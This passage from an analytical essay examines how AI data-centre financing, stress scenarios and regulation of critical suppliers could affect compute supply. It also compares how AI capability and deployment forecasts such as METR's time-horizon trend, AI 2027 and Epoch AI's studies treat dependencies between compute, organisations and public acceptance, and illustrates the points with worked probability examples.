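| Cash available for the loan | $140 million | $121 million |
| Loan payments | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ratio of cash to payments | 1.40 | 1.21 |

The project could still repay the loan in full, but it doesn't meet the condition. With $121 million a year, it can support a loan of only about $774 million, so the developer must find another $26 million. If the developer can't, the whole $1 billion project stops, and there is less compute a year or two later, when the data centre would have opened.

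A planning dispute could create a similar gap. If the developer had already borrowed $400 million at 7%, a year's delay would cost $28 million in interest.

Real lenders often renegotiate, since a half-built data centre is poor collateral. Projects also have different margins, so a 10% fall in forecasts would cancel some and not others. The industry as a whole would therefore lose compute more gradually than in this example.

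The risk is greater if chips need replacing before the loans that paid for them are repaid. The Bank of England reports that most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years and has paid for buildings rather than chips. It cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. If a company bought chips with a ten-year loan, repaid it in equal parts and had to replace the chips after five years, it would still owe half the loan.

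### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario assumes a severe shock and estimates the damage, but not how likely the shock is. The table compares two AI scenarios with the bank stress test that the Bank of England uses as a benchmark.

| Exercise | Assumed shock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England AI scenario, July 2026 | US shares fall 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens | UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points |
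| IMF scenario, January 2026 | A moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter credit | World growth is about 0.4 percentage points lower |
| Bank of England test of UK banks, 2025 | The UK economy shrinks by 5% and unemployment doubles | The banks withstand the losses |

In the Bank's AI scenario, costlier credit accounts for about half of the lost output and lower share prices for 36%. The Bank concludes that UK banks could cope because they had already passed the harsher test described in the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The scenario assumes that government debt markets keep working, and the Bank acknowledges that the consequences could be worse if they did not. Both AI scenarios measure lost output rather than lost compute, so neither shows how strongly financial losses would affect data centres.

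AI companies' shares could fall even if AI works well. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warns that stronger competition could reduce expected profits, and therefore investment, even if productivity rises as hoped. A hospital might then have cheap and useful agents while the companies behind them struggle to repay their loans.

A slowdown in AI demand need not be a crisis. The IMF's October forecast of 3.4% world growth in 2027 already assumes that the AI boom will moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* reports that the IMF also judged any overvaluation of shares to be milder than before the dot-com crash of 2001, because today's companies have stronger earnings.

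The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, mainly studied risks running in the opposite direction, from AI to finance. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how banks and investors use AI and treats a fall in AI shares only as an additional risk. The committee ranks the difficulty of monitoring AI systems as the most important problem, followed by dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models, which could lead many firms to sell at once. It also describes how the failure of an AI system that runs an electricity or telephone network could stop payments and trading.

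A partial test came in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, then recovered part of it. Morningstar reports the Bank's finding that hedge funds had amplified recent falls by cutting the borrowing they use to invest, but that little of the stress spread to other markets. This is evidence that the financial system can contain a shock, but it covers a brief fall in share prices, not a default by a large AI borrower. EconoTimes notes that lower-rated AI companies were already paying more to borrow.

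### Cash, chips and the telecom crash

The main reason to doubt a financial cascade is that the companies at its centre are financially strong. Most hyperscalers have low debt for their size and high credit ratings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft held roughly $420 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, according to their accounts. These large reserves would help them through a bad year, though they would cover less than seven months of the companies' planned spending for 2026. The companies can also cut that spending, which would protect their lenders but pass the loss to chip makers and builders.

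Compute also survives its owner's failure. A data centre is worth more running than idle, so lenders have a reason to keep it open and sell it. The telecom crash of 2000 to 2002 shows how this can work. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they forecast. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their products, an earlier form of circular financing.

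Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the long-distance carrier WorldCom followed in July. Shareholders and lenders lost billions, but both networks kept carrying traffic. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, and WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI. Cheap capacity then helped new internet businesses grow.

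US telecom investment roughly halved, and Lucent's revenue fell by more than two-thirds between 2000 and 2003. The drop in new construction did users little harm because so much fibre lay unused.

The harm a crash did to AI deployment would depend on its cause. If organisations wanted less AI than expected, there would be spare compute, and cancelling data centres would do little harm. If credit became scarce while demand stayed strong, customers would face a shortage of compute. The second case is plausible because the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes rising borrowing costs worldwide and suggests that AI investment may be contributing to them.

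Chips also do not stay useful for as long as fibre, which lasts for decades and can carry more traffic when engineers upgrade the equipment at each end. The Bank finds mixed evidence on how fast AI chips lose their value. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but rapid improvement could make them obsolete. Even if the chips still worked after a model's developer failed, a buyer might use them for something else, and the hospital would have to rebuild its agents around another model.

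### Critical third parties

Financial regulators have long supervised banks, but many banks now rely on the same few technology suppliers. The EU and the UK have responded with rules for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the authorities for banking, insurance and markets choose which suppliers are critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. They can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes, and fine those that withhold information, but they cannot fine a supplier simply for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using a supplier, which could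 itself cause disruption if the banks had no substitute ready.

In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the financial regulators then set and enforce the rules. A designated supplier must report serious incidents and test how it would cope with severe disruption. The rules took effect in January 2025, but in July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation. Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejects that description.

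Both regimes aim to keep services running, but neither limits how much a supplier may borrow. A cloud company could pass every test of its backups and still depend on a risky circular deal. The regimes also protect customers outside finance only indirectly. A hospital benefits if Amazon makes its cloud more reliable for banks, but under these rules no regulator checks the hospital's own AI suppliers.

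Cecchetti and colleagues observe that the main AI developers are outside financial supervision. A bank may get its model through a cloud company that regulators oversee, but the model's developer has no matching duties. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible while giving developers and intermediaries duties that match their knowledge and control. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that US federal bank regulators have instead left AI agents outside their guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse that approach.

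## How AI forecasts treat these dependencies

Developers and lenders plan data centres around forecasts of how good AI will become and how much customers will pay for it. A capability forecast predicts what AI models will be able to do in tests, while a deployment forecast predicts how widely people will use them and with what effect. An agent might write perfect discharge letters in a test, but a hospital gains nothing until it has connected the agent to its records and trained its nurses.

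Omitting a link between layers from a forecast is a mistake only if including it would noticeably change the answer, and whether it would do so depends on the question the forecast is meant to answer.

### Capability and deployment

The best-known capability trend is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 196 days, and the estimate is almost the same for the original and enlarged task sets.

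METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work in any job. The human testers were new to each project, so they were slower than an experienced employee would be. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such test.

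In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly on tasks where success was easy to check but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly a deployment forecast. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption will take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. They also cite a sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They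 expect such failures, and the rules that follow them, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

Forecasts of fast progress in AI capabilities and slow deployment can both be right. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* predicts that AI will transform several sciences but says that full deployment may take until after 2030.

### What each forecast includes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which a fictional company automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The story also covers public acceptance. Job losses lead to a protest in Washington, and a leaked memo about an untrustworthy model causes an outcry. The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, and in one of the two endings the committee slows the research.

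Some of the same forecasters later built the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of how compute, human researchers and AI assistance combine to speed up AI research. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simplified version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's estimates were:

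- AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
- That gain doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to a speed of 20 times, a gain of 19.

Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If a compute shortage lengthened the doubling time to seven months, the date would move to early 2029.

The August version also clarified that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves public resistance as a separate question. The assumption is legitimate, but readers who quote only the date may mistake that date for a prediction of what will happen.

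Epoch AI has studied compute supply most closely. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines four limits on training larger models: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and unavoidable delays in moving information between chips. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030* summarises the finding that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's looked technically feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the biggest obstacles.

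Even if the data centres are technically feasible, they may not be built in time. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, but states that it does not model in detail the obstacles to supplying that power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, has chapters on investment, energy and deployment.

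Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further in linking AI to the economy. In this simulation, investment buys compute, which improves AI. AI then automates tasks, and the extra output can pay for more investment. Adjustment costs slow the process. Users can change the assumptions and add policies, so the simulation is better for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date.

The table classifies how each forecast treats the links. "Models" means the forecast calculates an effect, "mentions" that it describes one without calculating it, and "sets aside" that it excludes the link by an explicit assumption.

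| Forecast | Compute to AI progress | Agents to organisations | Organisations to public acceptance | Public acceptance to compute or research | Money to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Models | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions |
| AI Futures Model | Models | Models, but only inside AI companies | Sets aside | Sets aside | Mentions |
| Epoch AI's scaling studies | Models | Mentions | Not among the four limits | Not among the four limits | Mentions |
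| *GATE* | Models | Models | Not among its main components | Lets users add policies | Models |
| METR's trend line | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Not a main limit in its argument | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions, as rules on how people use AI | Not a main limit in its argument |

METR's trend line omits all of these dependencies by design, because it relates only a model's time horizon to its release date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds compute, and derives that the horizon should grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued. But the derivation assumes that AI cannot speed up research without extra compute, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests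 it was already doing so by October 2026.

*AI 2027* is the only forecast in the table that touches on all five links, and it does so through a story. None of the six forecasts estimates the loop gain, which is the share of a compute failure that would feed back into compute supply.

### What assuming independence does

Suppose AI will be widely used by 2030 only if compute supply keeps growing, agents become reliable, organisations redesign their work, and the public permits enough construction. A forecaster gives each of these four conditions an 80% chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

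Other assumptions give very different answers, although each condition still has an 80% chance in every row:

| How the conditions are related | All four hold | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can fail | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 41% | 0.16% |
| A shared shock with a 10% chance defeats all four; otherwise they are independent | 56% | 10% |
| Perfectly correlated | 80% | 20% |

A forecaster who assumes the conditions are independent, when they tend to hold or fail together, underestimates the chance of success and greatly underestimates the chance of joint failure. In the third row, a single moderately likely shock, such as a financial crisis that stops construction and makes hospitals cancel projects, is enough to raise the chance of joint failure about sixtyfold.

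The first row shows the reverse problem, where success in one layer makes success in another less likely. For example, rapid construction of data centres seems to provoke public opposition. A forecaster who treated construction and public acceptance as independent would then overestimate the chance that both succeed.

The same problem affects forecasts that assume no slowdown. Suppose an automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if governments don't intervene, and there is a 30% chance that they intervene and delay it past that date. If these chances are independent, the coder has a 35% chance of arriving by the date. But intervention is more likely when progress is fast. If the chance of intervention is 50% in cases where the coder would otherwise have arrived by the date and 10% in the others, the overall chance of intervention is still 30%, but the coder's chance of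 arriving by the date falls to 25%.

Assuming independence can also lead a hospital to overestimate how much retrying helps its own agents. If a model succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75%. But METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises the overall rate only to 58%. The hospital would need a fallback other than retrying for the tasks that always fail.

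The same arithmetic applies to detailed scenarios, since ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts this tradeoff and argues that a specific story is useful even when it is unlikely. That is a reason to judge such a scenario by whether events move in its general direction, and not to reject it because one detail fails.

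Forecasters can avoid assuming independence by estimating the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. If the compute supply condition has an 80% chance of holding, and the next three then have chances of 90%, 95% and 95%, the probability that all four hold is 65%. The estimates may still be wrong, but the forecaster has had to consider how the conditions depend on each other.

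### O-rings and weak links

In Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so excellent work on most tasks cannot compensate for very poor work on one. The title refers to the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

When the qualities of the tasks multiply, improving one task adds more if the others go well. Suppose a hospital discharge has four tasks, and the nurses and agents do three of them at 95% quality. Raising the fourth from 95% to 100% then adds about 4 percentage points to the quality of the discharge. If the other three are at 50%, the same improvement adds less than 1 point. Organisations with good procedures therefore have more reason to buy a good agent than organisations with poor procedures.

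In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti focus on weak links, which are tasks that machines cannot yet do well and that other tasks cannot easily replace. As AI improves the other tasks, the weak links increasingly limit total output. In their projections, automation speeds up economic growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

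A simple version, in which every unit of output needs all the tasks in fixed amounts, shows why the gains can be small. If AI does a share s of the work x times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

Suppose half of the work in a hospital discharge is paperwork and the other half is examining the patient and talking to the family. An agent that does the paperwork ten times as fast would let the same staff discharge 1.8 times as many patients. Even if the agent did the paperwork instantly, the number would only double. A capability forecast that tracked only the paperwork would show enormous progress, but a deployment forecast would also have to account for the time staff spend with patients and families.

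Weak links differ from cascades. In the O-ring model, a badly done task destroys the value of the other tasks but does not make the people doing them fail. A model can therefore include every weak link without including any way for failure to spread. Substitution affects both, because when a hospital has a fallback for a task, that task limits output less and passes on less of a failure.

Research at AI companies provides a partial test of these dependencies. Compute for experiments might be a weak link, in which case faster researchers would achieve little without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent speed-up is evidence against the strictest version of this view. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled because of more research labour, including AI labour, while compute growth did not accelerate. Davidson still thinks compute could limit progress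 later, and some new methods may work only at larger scales.

Code output provides similar but less direct evidence. According to a comment on Kwa's calculation of speed-ups at Anthropic, code output could at most double if half of researchers' time originally went on other work and that work were a strict bottleneck. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, which is possible under the fixed-amounts formula only if other work originally took no more than an eighth of the time. Alternatively, much of the new code may go towards testing ideas that lead nowhere, in which case code output is a poor measure of progress.

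### In defence of simple forecasts

A forecaster who extends a trend line does not need to list every obstacle, because past obstacles such as chip shortages, slow permits and cautious managers have already affected the data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead argues that any problems with the honesty and judgement of AI agents should likewise already show up in the measured speed-up of programmers. But Halstead adds that if judgement improves more slowly than technical skill and the work needs both, judgement will hold progress back more in future than it did before.

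The same limit applies to public opposition. Most data centre cancellations came in 2025 and 2026, so a trend fitted mostly to earlier years reflects very little of it. Extending that trend assumes that friction continues at its past level rather than growing.

A second defence is that losing a link may matter less than it seems when compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would make up the loss of a tenth of its compute in about seven weeks, and the loss of half in about ten and a half months. If opposition has cancelled very roughly a tenth of expected new US capacity, as estimated earlier, the cancellations would hardly change a capability forecast, provided that growth continued as before.

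Slower growth matters more than a single loss. At 2.2-fold growth a year, $15 billion of compute becomes $1 trillion in about 5.3 years, but at 1.8-fold growth it takes 7.1. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in project size to add about a year of planning and construction, which moves its estimate for the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Forecasters could include planning disputes in the same calculation as extra lead time, without a full theory of public opinion.

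AI companies can also advance by using AI themselves, whether or not hospitals and banks adopt it. The central loop in *AI 2027* runs inside one company, on computers it already has. A capability forecast can therefore reasonably pay little attention to ordinary customers in the short run. Over several years, however, customers and investors have to pay for the next generation of data centres, so internal use delays the effect of lost funding on AI progress but does not remove it.

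The speed-up of 2026 partly supports the defence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. The speed-up happened while voters across the country were rejecting data centres, but the chips that produced the gains were in buildings that developers had planned before most of those votes. Any effect of the 2026 rejections on capability would therefore come later.

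### Forecasts against events

Capability forecasts have often been too cautious about software. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, she judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

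*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. After allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers took, the reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

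In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as it had predicted. By August, their estimate was 70% to 90%. The 65% average combines very different results, as the table shows.

| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Capability | Looked too low by March |
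| Less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 (August version of the AI Futures Model) | Capability, driven by use inside AI companies | METR's November findings implied about 1.7-fold |
| *AI 2027* on how much AI speeds up programming | Deployment inside AI companies | 17% of the prediction in the first grading |
| *AI 2027* on the revenue of leading AI companies | Deployment | 80% of the prediction at first, later above it |
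| *AI 2027* on how prominent AI is as a public concern | Public acceptance | The authors' biggest error, with no rise in the survey they used |
| A US backlash against data centres (State of AI Report) | Public acceptance | Partly right |

The programming and revenue figures come from a discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts. An overall score can be misleading, because benchmark results and data-centre construction kept the average up while the effect on programmers' work fell far short of the prediction. Revenue then rose faster than the scenario predicted, even though most firms in the international survey of executives still reported no effect on productivity. Both can be true if a minority of heavy users, such as software companies, pay for most of the AI.

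In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the 1.7-fold figure from METR's estimates and calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think that an AI system able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also call for a pause. If governments or companies agreed to one, that assumption would no longer hold, and nobody could tell from events whether the date was right.

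The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These forecasters use the same model, yet their medians differ by up to about two years. That gap is larger than the delay from many of the supply problems they leave out, so modelling those problems better would not yet make the forecast precise.

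Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), an older forecast, already considered compute and electricity. It predicted human-level AI by 2027 and a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030 that would use more than a fifth of US electricity. It treated environmental rules as an obstacle that the government should remove. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade.

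Not every forecaster overlooked public opposition. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, predicted that the backlash against data centres would affect the 2026 elections. The backlash became a campaign issue, but the report gave itself only partial credit because the prediction also required it to affect the results. Its overall record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The survey used to grade *AI 2027* showed no rise in concern while local opposition was growing, so a national poll may be a poor predictor of whether a county will approve a data centre.

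*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to score because its forecast spans decades and less than two years have passed. The survey of executives fits its account of slow adoption in most firms. Software development fits it less well, since many programmers reorganised their work around agents within a year or so. The speed-up at Anthropic is a larger challenge if it continues, because it shows that one kind of organisation can adopt AI quickly and use it to improve AI. The essay would gain support if other industries still lagged by 2030 despite much better models, and lose support if hospitals and banks redesigned their work as fast as software companies have.
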